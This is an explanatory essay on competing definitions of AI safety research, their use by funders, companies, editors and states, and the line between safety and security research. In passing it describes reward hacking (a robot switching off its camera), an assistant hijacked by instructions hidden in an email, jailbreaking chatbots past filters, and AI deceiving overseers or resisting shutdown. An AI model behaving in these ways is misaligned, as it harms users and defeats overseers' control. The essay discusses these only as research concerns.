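# Defining AI safety research, and organising its funding and publication internationally

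## What is AI safety research, and who needs a definition of it?

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It includes theoretical work on whether advanced machines would share human goals, laboratory tests of what chatbots will help users do, and proposals for governing the companies that build these systems.

People who work in AI safety do not agree on what makes a topic part of the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a definition close to the one above but reports that no consensus has emerged. ETO, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts research papers by subject. It found no authoritative journal of AI safety and no single category for it in the leading repositories, so its staff had to write a definition before they could count papers on it.

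### The basic terms

Much of the present argument concerns general-purpose AI. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as summarising a contract or writing computer code, whereas older systems did one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains how companies build such models. The model is a network of simple processing units in layers, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Training sets the weights. The model receives an example and produces an output, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the next output is slightly better. The first stage, pre-training, repeats this over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer.

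All this needs compute, meaning specialised chips and the software and infrastructure that run them. Pre-training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few companies can afford. The companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers. They usually sell systems, which combine a model with other parts. For example, ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content processing to a model such as GPT-5.

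According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), ordinary software safety engineering is not enough for AI because training, rather than a written list of rules, produces the structures that control a model's behaviour, and people cannot read the weights that contain them.

Three kinds of research bear on these models: safety, security and capabilities. An assistant that reads a person's email and drafts replies can illustrate all three. Safety research looks for ways to prevent harms such as the assistant deleting the notice of a hospital appointment when its owner asks it to tidy the inbox. Security research protects AI systems and their users against deliberate adversaries, such as a thief who hides instructions in an email to make the assistant forward the owner's bank statements. Capabilities research makes the assistant able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply,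 for example by handling two hundred messages at half the price. But one piece of work can do all three. A training method that made the assistant follow its owner's wishes more faithfully would prevent the deletion, might stop the theft, and would very likely attract subscribers.

### From accidents to government institutes

People worried about harmful machines before the present field of AI safety existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists some predecessors: a proposal from more than twenty years earlier to formalise Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, a 2015 open letter signed by many AI researchers, and work on very advanced AI by the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Much of that work was philosophical. Amodei and his colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted problems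 that machine learning researchers could run experiments on straight away.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poorly designed AI systems. It notes that public discussion already used the term "AI safety" for reducing the risk of accidents, and it adopts that term. It sorts accidents by what went wrong, with an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its example.

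The designer of a cleaning robot may have given it the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning fast may knock over a vase, which is a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its camera, which is reward hacking. Or the designer may have the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object on the floor. This is the problem of scalable oversight. In the remaining cases, the objective is right but the learning goes wrong. The robot may try out a wet mop on an electrical socket (a failure of safe exploration), or use harsh cleaning materials in an office because they worked well in a factory (distributional shift, a difference between the conditions of training and use).

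The proposals for avoiding side effects are "concrete" in the sense that each is precise enough for somebody to test and find its flaws. One could subtract from the robot's reward a penalty proportional to the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state of the room, *s*ᵢ, and its state at the start, *s*₀. The vase would be safer, but the robot would also resist every other change to the room, including changes that people make. A better penalty compares the room with what it would have looked like had the robot done nothing. That also fails in some cases, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause a lot of damage.

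Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with setting the field's early technical agenda. The paper lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related and urgent topics that its own five problems do not cover. It also avoids scenarios about superintelligent machines, on the grounds that they are unnecessary to the argument and likely to produce speculation without precision.

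The scope of AI safety later widened. By 2022 Hendrycks and colleagues had published a second survey of open problems, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes as extending the field to the monitoring of systems and the safety of the setting in which people use them. Governments then adopted the term. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, they declared that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity. Amodei and colleagues had treated misuse and security as related topics, separate from their own. From late 2023 governments also founded institutes to test advanced models. The American institute said its purpose was to understand and mitigate risks from advanced AI, a much broader category than accidents, and the British one has since replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name.

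The *International AI Safety Report*, which came out of the same summit, shows how quickly such a boundary can move. The first edition, in January 2025, dealt with bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues left all four out of the second, published under the same title thirteen months later, to concentrate on risks that arise with the most capable systems. They narrowed the scope because uncertainty is greatest about those risks and a United Nations panel was to cover the broader concerns.

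### Four users of a definition

Funders use a definition of AI safety research to decide who may apply. A team that wants to study whether hiring software rejects older applicants would qualify under a call for work on "harms from AI systems", but would be turned down before anyone read its methods if the call asked for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. This example is invented, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini document the pattern behind it. Researchers often treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to AI safety or outside it, even though the purpose of that work is to reduce harm from AI. Funding may be divided in the same way. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a set of interviews with experts about research on human beings in AI safety and AI ethics, one participant said of efforts to bring the two communities together that "the safety groups have money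 and presence". This is one person's impression, but it suggests that applicants whose work isn't counted as safety research could miss out on funding.

A company uses a definition of safety research when it reports how much of its effort goes to safety. In September 2026, the frontier developer Anthropic published figures on its own research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation as one of three measures that outsiders might follow over time. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development during one week in July. Anthropic called this estimate conservative, but added that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

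The number also depends on what the company counts as "safety". Bengio and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that rewards answers people prefer, as a way to improve a model's performance. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list research on the same method among work that prevents harm. A company could therefore honestly count the same experiments as either safety work or performance work. Reporters can also change the label. Ghaffary's Bloomberg story, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the compute as going to "safety monitoring", which would ordinarily mean something narrower than safety work.

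Outsiders who try to check such claims have to decide for themselves what counts as safety research. *safety blogs*, an independent analysis, gathered 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had a language model sort them into safety, capabilities and other by title, which is weak evidence. A companion post, *how much of ai labs research is safety*, reports a robust fall in Anthropic's safety share, but notes that the share of actual research may not have changed and the product side of the company may only have become more vocal. The measure matters to Anthropic because its *2026 Public Benefit Report* lists solving "the technical problems of AI safety" as the first of five goals by which it asks the public to judge it.

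A definition of AI safety research can determine which publication rules a journal or laboratory applies. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code under which safety researchers would have to share their research artefacts publicly and disclose the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The code is meant to let outsiders challenge the claims of a close-knit community. An editor who has adopted such a code might receive a paper on a new way to get a chatbot past its safeguards. She would be expected to release everything, including the working attack, if she counted the paper as safety research. If she counted it as security research, she might prefer to hold back the details until the developer had repaired the flaw.

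A state has to decide what to share with a rival. States already share some things. For example, China, India, Japan and the United Kingdom all nominated experts to the panel that advised on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which pools published evidence about capabilities and risks. Sharing unpublished research is harder, because a government must first be confident that the research will not help the rival build something the government fears.

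*Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) recounts a Cold War precedent for this problem. In August 1982 the US Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optics meeting in San Diego. The papers were unclassified, but some had possible military uses and Soviet scientists were attending. The next month, a National Academy of Sciences panel responded by distinguishing basic research, which universities do and which produces knowledge of nature, from the know-how used to make hardware. The panel argued that the Soviet Union got its useful technology mostly from equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade, so the government should leave university research alone. It added that controls would make the United States lose exchanges in fields where Soviet scientists were strong, such as plasma physics. A government that offered a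 rival its safety research but withheld its capabilities research would be relying on a similar distinction.

### Boundary-work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn noticed that the panel separated basic research from its applications or linked the two, depending on what it was asking for. It said basic research had little to do with weapons when it wanted to keep government controls away from universities, but called it the foundation of American technological leadership when it wanted money for them. Both statements can be true, since basic knowledge does turn into products over time.

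Gieryn called this boundary-work. He studied how people separate science from other activities in practice, such as when a school teaches chemistry but not alchemy, or when the US National Science Foundation funds physicists but not psychics. Philosophers had long looked instead for the feature that separates science from everything else, which Karl Popper proposed was that evidence can, in principle, refute a scientific theory. Gieryn argued that scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to distinguish it from a rival, partly to win authority and resources. He expected boundary-work where a profession wants to expand into territory that others claim, shut out competitors, or protect its autonomy by placing the blame for bad consequences elsewhere.

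The physicist John Tyndall did the first of these in Victorian England. He presented science as useful, observable fact when arguing against the clergy, and as pure theory when arguing against engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs the public thought owed little to universities.

Gieryn thought the same style would also be useful for marking off specialties within science. *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (2021) applies this idea to a dispute close to AI safety, over whether the lived experience of marginalised people counts as a source of knowledge about machine learning. Some researchers widen the field to admit it, while others expel it. Within AI safety, a participant in *Studying People to Study AI* complained that the field had yet to accept studies of human beings as a necessary part of evaluation, and the paper warns of gatekeeping. According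 to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, an ethnography of the field by Ahmed and colleagues (2024) found a community that has its own jargon, relies heavily on trust and reputation, and has a large influence on policy for its size. Boundaries probably matter a great deal to the people inside such a community.

Boundary-work helps to explain why the disagreement over AI safety persists. Funders, companies, editors and governments each need a definition for a different purpose, and each stands to gain or lose depending on what the definition includes, so there is little reason to expect them to agree on one. The idea also suggests checking whether an organisation defines safety broadly when it reports its spending and narrowly when it deals with a regulator.

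It does not show that any particular boundary is wrong. In Gieryn's own history of phrenology, the doctrine that bumps on the skull reveal character, the anatomists of early nineteenth-century Edinburgh had positions and reputations to protect, and they kept the phrenologist George Combe out of a university chair and largely out of the Royal Society of Edinburgh's debates. They also had good arguments. Combe's critics held that his theory was too vague to test properly. When the philosopher William Hamilton reported experiments that seemed to contradict one of its claims, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, which dealt in approximate sizes and did not need Hamilton's exact measurements. Gieryn did not accuse the people in his cases of bad faith, because science really is both pure and applied, and they had only picked the side that suited them. Amodei and colleagues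 deserve the same allowance. Leaving superintelligence out of their agenda probably made it easier for other machine learning researchers to take it seriously, but they may also have been right that the debate about superintelligence lacked precision.

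## Which definitions are in use, and what does each leave out?

Four definitions of AI safety research recur in the literature, based on unintended behaviour, threats to humanity's survival, the approach of safety engineering, or harm of any kind. To see how they differ, suppose that four teams apply to the same AI safety fund. The first wants to test whether a hiring program rejects qualified older applicants more often than younger ones. The second wants to prove that a machine that learns its goals from people's choices will, under stated assumptions, let those people switch it off. The third, a team of biologists, wants to write test questions that measure how much a chatbot knows about making biological weapons. The fourth, a team of car engineers, wants to find out why a self-driving car brakes late in fog.

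### Four definitions

The accidents Amodei and colleagues wrote about in 2016 were cases of unintended behaviour. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series from CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, similarly defines AI safety as an area of machine learning research that identifies the causes of unintended behaviour and develops tools to make systems work safely and reliably. It groups the problems into robustness, assurance and specification. A robust system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings. Assurance means that human operators can analyse and understand the system, and specification means making it do what its designer intended. The fog study is about robustness and the proof is about specification.

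CSET restricts the field to technical solutions, so teaching drivers when to take the wheel back from a self-driving car would not qualify, although CSET thinks operator training deserves substantial attention. The word "unintended" also excludes deliberate harm, which does occur. CSET's later study *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which draws on more than 200 real cases, identifies six ways AI causes harm and divides them into intentional and unintentional.

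The *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that funds research, covers a much smaller range of harms. It concerns existential catastrophes, which permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, for instance through extinction. Research qualifies if it analyses the most probable ways AI could cause such a catastrophe, or works out which research could make one less likely. Technical research qualifies if its success could help reduce the risk to "extremely low levels". Examples include designing objectives that give an AI system no incentive to deceive its overseers or amass resources, and protecting advanced AI against cyberattacks, which many people would call security research.

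Work on preventing lesser harms, such as collisions between self-driving cars or racial discrimination by software that predicts reoffending, does not automatically count under the definition, and neither does work on making AI systems more competent in general. Such work can still qualify as part of "a coherent plan" for applying it to existential risk. The car engineers could not simply submit their fog study, but they might succeed if they explained convincingly how its results would carry over to far more powerful systems. The institute is defining only "existential safety", so it does not deny that the fog study is safety research of some sort.

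Some engineers want to make AI safer in the same way they have long made aircraft and power stations safer. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as freedom from "unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". In technical terms, risk is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. An engineer starts from a hazard, such as a car misreading a "slow down" sign in fog, and estimates how likely it is to hurt someone and how badly. Since complex technology is rarely free of risk, somebody has to judge how much is acceptable. Habli thinks the people exposed to the risk, or representatives they trust, should help make that judgement.

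Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with physical injury and damage to property, and more recently with psychological health and the environment. Habli assigns malicious harm to security. He regards discrimination, misinformation and violations of privacy as serious whichever field they belong to, and he wants safety engineers to consider them where they contribute to harm. His approach suits a car better than a chatbot, as he largely acknowledges. The developer of a general-purpose model often avoids stating exactly what it is for, so nobody can list its hazards with much confidence. A hospital that uses the model often cannot inspect it or its training data.

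Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the widest of the four definitions, which they call the Safety Conception. Under it, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. They deny that this is so broad as to be trivial, because plenty of ethical work on AI is not about harm. For example, a political philosopher might ask whether a company has any right to its power over its users, even if it uses that power well. Other researchers study how to give a rejected loan applicant an explanation and a chance to challenge the decision, or how AI might make new forms of political representation possible. Research that questions whether an outcome is harmful, or whether anyone can measure it, often falls outside the field as well.

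Applied to the four applications, the definitions give these results:

| Project | Unintended behaviour | Existential safety | Safety engineering | All harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of hiring software for bias | Arguable: the bias is probably unintended, but the audit may not find its cause | No, unless part of a plan to reduce existential risk | Only if the bias leads to physical or psychological harm | Yes |
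| Proof about reward learning | Yes, as specification | Yes, if it helps to analyse advanced AI | Probably not: it concerns no particular system or use | Yes |
| Test of bioweapons knowledge | Mostly no: the user intends the harm | Yes, if such a weapon could threaten humanity's future | No: malicious harm belongs to security | Yes |
| Study of late braking in fog | Yes, as robustness | No, unless part of a plan to reduce existential risk | Yes | Yes |

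Every application qualifies under the Safety Conception, but none qualifies under all four definitions. The biologists' test is the hardest to classify. A chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen may be working as its designers intended, in which case the danger comes from the person asking. But if the developer had trained it to refuse, the explanation would be unintended behaviour, and the test would count as safety research even under CSET's definition.

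The Safety Conception also has a difficulty, because whether work counts as AI safety depends on what the researchers are trying to do. The audit would count if the auditors wanted to make the hiring software fairer to future applicants, but it might not if they were seeking justice through compensation for people the software had already rejected.

### The argument for including every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini begin with a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. The manifest concept of something is the one people believe they are applying, whereas the operative concept is the one that determines how they apply the word. For example, a club may describe itself as open to all but admit only its members' friends. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the Safety Conception is close to the manifest concept of AI safety, since many researchers would probably agree with it if asked, but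 they complain that the field often operates with a narrower concept.

One narrower concept, which they call the Catastrophic Conception, limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems. They find it in the Wikipedia article on AI safety, which starts with harm of every kind but then says the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. They also find it in a research agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues that emphasises "long-term and long-tail risks". The AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical work, gives the danger that misaligned AI poses to civilisation as its main reason for existing.

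Harding and Kirk-Giannini selected these statements and did not count how many researchers say otherwise. One of their examples also seems doubtful. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote about the concern behind "AGI safety" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). They take him to be describing the whole field of AI safety, but he may have been describing only AGI safety.

The Engineering Conception, their other target, makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering. They point out that this has to mean more than a shared wish to prevent harm, or it would be the same as the Safety Conception. It must mean that research belongs to the field only if it uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood. That would exclude Nick Bostrom's theoretical argument that advanced machines would tend to accumulate resources whatever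 their goals, and also proposals to license models according to the compute used to train them. Habli wants AI safety to build on established methods, but his definition doesn't prescribe any.

Researchers may have good reasons for using a narrower concept than the one they profess. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, the branch of philosophy that assesses and tries to improve concepts, to argue that researchers should stop doing this. They propose that a definition of AI safety should explain why the field's central research programmes belong together and help to reduce the harm that AI causes.

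The Safety Conception explains why seemingly unrelated work counts as AI safety research. A philosopher who asks whether intelligent agents would seek power and a programmer who writes software to detect strange inputs both want to prevent harm. The Catastrophic Conception poorly explains why the programmer's work counts, because most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it has no special connection with catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that large and small harms often share a cause. For example, the text a language model learned from leads it to produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs.

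This continuity is one of their main reasons for including bias, misinformation and privacy. An AI system that destroyed democracy would do on a large scale what misinformation researchers already study on a small one. The argument works less well for some other pairs of problems. It is unclear what an audit of hiring software would teach about a machine that resists being switched off, although both problems may come from an objective that omits something people care about.

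Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities to argue that their definition would also reduce harm. In the community organised around the Safety Conception, funders rank projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and governments consult the people who know most about preventing it. The other two communities do the same, but one considers only catastrophic harms from future systems and the other considers only engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that each restriction would probably lead to more harm, because some good projects would go unfunded and some useful experts would not be consulted.

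They also describe a kind of gatekeeping. Two papers might report similar experiments on a present-day model, with only one explaining how the results bear on future systems. The researchers who bother to explain this will be those who already accept the Catastrophic Conception, so only their paper will count as AI safety.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that work on social harms and work on catastrophic harms should appear at the same conferences, that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders should be open to proposals that never mention catastrophe.

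### Can a field that covers every harm set priorities?

The most serious objection to the Safety Conception is that it would make the field too big to manage. After the Bletchley summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun". Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, asks readers to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American agency that protects workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He argues that no agency or profession could do all this. He also fears that people trying to stop criminals from making bioweapons would get caught up in political quarrels about the ethnic diversity of computer-generated pictures.

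Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that their definition would not push catastrophic risks down the list. Work on these risks would lose its automatic priority, but it would still come first if it prevented the most harm. (They suspect that it would not.)

They are right about what the definition implies, but they assume that somebody can rank projects by the harm they would prevent. The funders in their best community already do this, so we would expect that community to do well. A real committee would have to compare the audit, whose benefits it could roughly estimate from the number of older applicants, with the proof, which might help to prevent an enormous harm or might never apply to any machine that gets built. A hospital can treat sprained ankles and heart attacks in the same emergency department because its doctors agree about which is worse, but AI safety researchers have no such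 agreement. A committee that cannot make the comparison might reasonably fall back on a crude rule, such as considering only catastrophes, but that would be a good rule only if catastrophes deserved most of the money.

I don't think this defeats the Safety Conception as a definition of the field, because a funder's remit can be narrower than its field. A cancer charity does not have to deny that heart disease is a medical problem. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute can openly fund only existential safety without claiming that the bias audit belongs to another field.

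In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) raise a more specific objection from engineering. They would widen safety engineering to include psychological harms, citing social media as a precedent because evidence about its effects on users led to new regulation. But they would leave out systemic harms, such as AI reinforcing existing injustice, because current safety methods cannot deal with them. For example, an engineer can estimate how often a car will brake late, but not how often a news feed will weaken a democracy. This is a good reason for safety engineers to be careful about what they promise, but it puts systemic harms outside AI safety only if one already accepts that safety engineers decide what belongs there.

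### How the word "safety" widened

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how the meaning of "safety" has spread, but does not defend a definition. It uses an idea from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed in 2016 that concepts to do with harm tend to broaden over time. In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at somebody weaker. The concept then expanded vertically, to milder cases such as a single act or an unintended one, and horizontally, to different kinds of behaviour such as shunning a colleague at work or intimidating someone online.

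Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. International standards for electronic systems and road vehicles use this meaning. They argue that safety in AI has crept horizontally, to new kinds of harm such as systemic injustices and existential risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked in 2023 for an "expansive" definition and listed discriminatory hiring software, the erosion of democratic institutions and even poor labour practices in the AI supply chain. Safety has also crept vertically, to milder harms. Engineers used to consider psychological harm only when it was severe, such as trauma, but some researchers now want safety tests for chatbots to cover users' emotional wellbeing.

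Fearnley and Habli attribute the change mainly to the technology. An older nuclear power station was a largely closed system with well-understood ways of failing, so it could do only certain kinds of damage. Millions of people talk to a chatbot about anything they like, and it can upset or mislead them.

They decline to say whether the widening is good or bad overall, but they think it has both good and bad effects. One benefit concerns safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "safety" can refer to many harms, developers have to state which ones their safety case covers. The drawbacks include quarrels within the field and the risk that, if everything is a safety issue, the word will no longer help anyone decide what to do.

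The analysis depends heavily on its starting point. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) gives a different history, in which the AI safety community formed around fears that AI could endanger humanity. Fairness research began separately, among data-mining specialists, and grew after ProPublica reported racial inequalities in software used in pretrial detention decisions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini likewise say that the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety". If so, existential risk was part of AI safety from the start.

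It is also uncertain how bias fits into this account. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, notes that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a matter of safety, and connects its approach with conventional safety science. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety, so their account is more convincing about how AI researchers and engineers use the word differently than about how the AI field has changed.

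### What the published papers are about

Another way to find out what a field covers is to read its papers, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) did in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus, up to 1 November 2023, for papers whose titles, abstracts or keywords combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They then narrowed the search with terms for the stages of a system's life, from design to removal, which left 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by tracing related papers through citations, starting from 11 influential works (snowball sampling).

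Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not clearly present safe AI as part of their motivation, or applied only to one narrow use. They read the remaining 383 in full, gave each a set of keywords, and used these to sort the papers by risk and method.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found eight types of risk. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled examples that make a classifier unreliable. The second largest dealt with lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing why a model produced an answer, and the third with misspecified systems. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", covered machines that rewrite their own code or tamper with their own reward, and included a few papers directly about existential risk. The most common method was to devise an algorithm and test it, while about a tenth of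 the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural continuation of safety work in fields such as aviation, and that its breadth is evidence against the view that it is mainly about existential risk.

The review is good evidence that a large body of peer-reviewed research presented as safety work deals with the ordinary reliability of AI systems. It is weaker evidence about the people who call themselves AI safety researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out most preprints and all discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and they acknowledge that these forums are central to certain communities in the field. Researchers who worry about catastrophe are especially likely to write there. Some of their work is also hard to see in the review's categories, because papers on machines whose goals conflict with human preferences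 went into another group, "lack of control enforcement". The search ended less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

The choice of search words also affects which papers are found. "Robust" is common in statistics and brings in a lot of work on noisy data, while none of the three word stems picks out fairness, privacy or misinformation. The search would have found the audit of hiring software only if the auditors had used one of the chosen words. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did find papers on trust, accountability and privacy, but the range of problems they report is mostly within engineering, so it gives only limited support to those who want social harms included.

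### Present harms and catastrophic risks

*AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) brought the dispute about social harms to readers of *Science*. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson led the work on the White House's Blueprint. They noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models.

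Lazar and Nelson considered the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions that make and use it. In their view, unless somebody restrains companies, they will use advanced technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights and democracy, so making AI safe includes protecting those values.

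They believed this approach was needed for future dangers as well as present ones. The test of bioweapons knowledge shows why they might be right. It measures what a chatbot can explain, but the danger also depends on who can buy the materials and whether suppliers check their customers, which no experiment on the model will reveal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, wants different problems to have different names. He told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different projects, and that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, made a similar point more mildly, saying that people who are worried about deepfakes should say "deepfakes". Yudkowsky also guessed that researchers on bias were broadening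 the term to stop efforts to prevent extinction. His only evidence was his claim that most of them scorned the subject.

Nelson replied in the same article that the broad meaning came first. Academic researchers and the companies' trust and safety teams had always understood safety broadly, she said, and the British government was trying to narrow it. Albergotti remembers the reverse, with a small group worried about catastrophe using the term for most of a decade while people who studied bias saw themselves as working in a different field. In Gieryn's terms this is boundary-work, since each history makes the other side the newcomer. The 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues fits neither history well, because it treated fairness as a separate topic but also avoided superintelligence.

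Some critics who focus on present harms do not want to be included in AI safety at all. In a speech on the first day of the Bletchley summit, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, noted that many people applauded her for mentioning current harms, but objected that the speech still tied policymaking to the idea of "safe AI", an objection that a broader definition would not resolve.

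Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh give a more practical reason to stop equating AI safety with existential risk. If the public thinks safety measures exist only to prevent extinction, people who do not believe in that danger may oppose the measures, including ones that would protect them from faulty cars. The broad definition raises a similar worry. Someone who attended a meeting of a White House advisory committee told Albergotti that this definition groups political matters, such as content moderation, with non-political ones, such as reducing the risk of bioweapons. AI safety might then become synonymous with what conservatives regard as "woke AI".

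Researchers from the two sides do sometimes meet. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November 2023 event, co-organised by Lazar, that brought AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Such meetings may well help them share methods, but are less likely to settle what to fund first, because that depends largely on how likely people think a catastrophe is. Somebody who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years will see the bias audit as a distraction, while somebody who finds this far-fetched will think the money for the proof should go to people whom software already treats unfairly.

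## How does safety research differ from security research?

The usual test is whether the harm requires an adversary. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist because heavy rain obscured its cameras' view, work on preventing such crashes is safety research. If the car hits the cyclist because a criminal took control of it, work on keeping criminals out is security research. Habli uses this test to divide the two fields.

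### The adversary test

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) explains the test with an example from computer networking. Alice sends Bob a message, *m*, over a noisy line. To let him detect errors, she attaches a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number computed from the message by a public formula. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives, and if he gets a different number, he knows something has gone wrong. This works against noise, but not against Eve, who wants to deceive Bob and can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. Alice therefore needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which also depends on a secret key, *k*, that only she and Bob know.

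Bob gets the wrong message whether the cause is noise or Eve, but only Eve adapts to Alice's defences. A method that works against one may be useless against the other, which is a good reason to have separate specialists.

Lin and colleagues define AI safety as "the property of an AI system to avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes", despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as remaining "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". A secure system protects confidential information, prevents unauthorised changes, and keeps working while under attack. A security problem requires an asset, such as a model's weights, an adversary who wants to steal or damage it, and a vulnerability that gives the adversary a way in. Hospital software has a safety problem if it misreads an X-ray because of a flaw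 in the image, and a security problem if it does so because somebody tampered with its training data. Bias and existential risk both fall under safety, since neither requires an attacker.

People seem to agree more about what security means than about what safety means. According to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, experts universally take AI security to mean protecting models from external threats such as hacks and data breaches. Some limit safety to reliability, while others include deepfakes and biased decisions.

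Lin and colleagues also describe how safety and security failures can cause each other. A security breach causes a safety failure when an attacker hijacks a car and it crashes, or when an intruder disables the emergency shutdown for a faulty system. A safety flaw can also help an attacker. If training leaves a model too ready to follow instructions, a thief can more easily manipulate it by hiding instructions in an email. Repairs can also create new weaknesses, and making a model easier to understand helps its developers find faults but may also help attackers find them.

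None of this refutes the test. Towns have separate police and fire services even though a burglar can start a fire and a fire can leave a building open to burglars. The test is harder to apply when it is unclear whether there is an adversary, or whom the adversary is attacking.

### Where the test breaks down

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to write letters that will persuade pensioners to hand over their savings, and it does. The customer is an adversary because he means harm. But he has not attacked the chatbot, and its data and algorithms are intact, so the case does not fit Lin and colleagues' definition of security. It fits their definition of safety only if the harm was "unintended", and that depends on whose intention counts, as it does with the test of bioweapons knowledge.

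Lin and colleagues divide misuse between safety and security. They count relying on a chatbot's mistaken medical advice as a safety matter, and tricking a chatbot into bypassing its filters as a security matter. The customer did neither, because he simply asked. Their summary of work on chatbots puts avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety and preventing intentional misuse under security, so a project that trains chatbots to refuse requests like his could go under either heading.

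Lin and colleagues point out that the first *International AI Safety Report* distinguished the two fields differently. It counted preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety, and defined security as resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. Under these definitions, the classification depends more on the target than the motive, so the fraudulent letters become a safety problem. Safety researchers therefore also have to consider criminals, whom the adversary test was meant to leave to security researchers.

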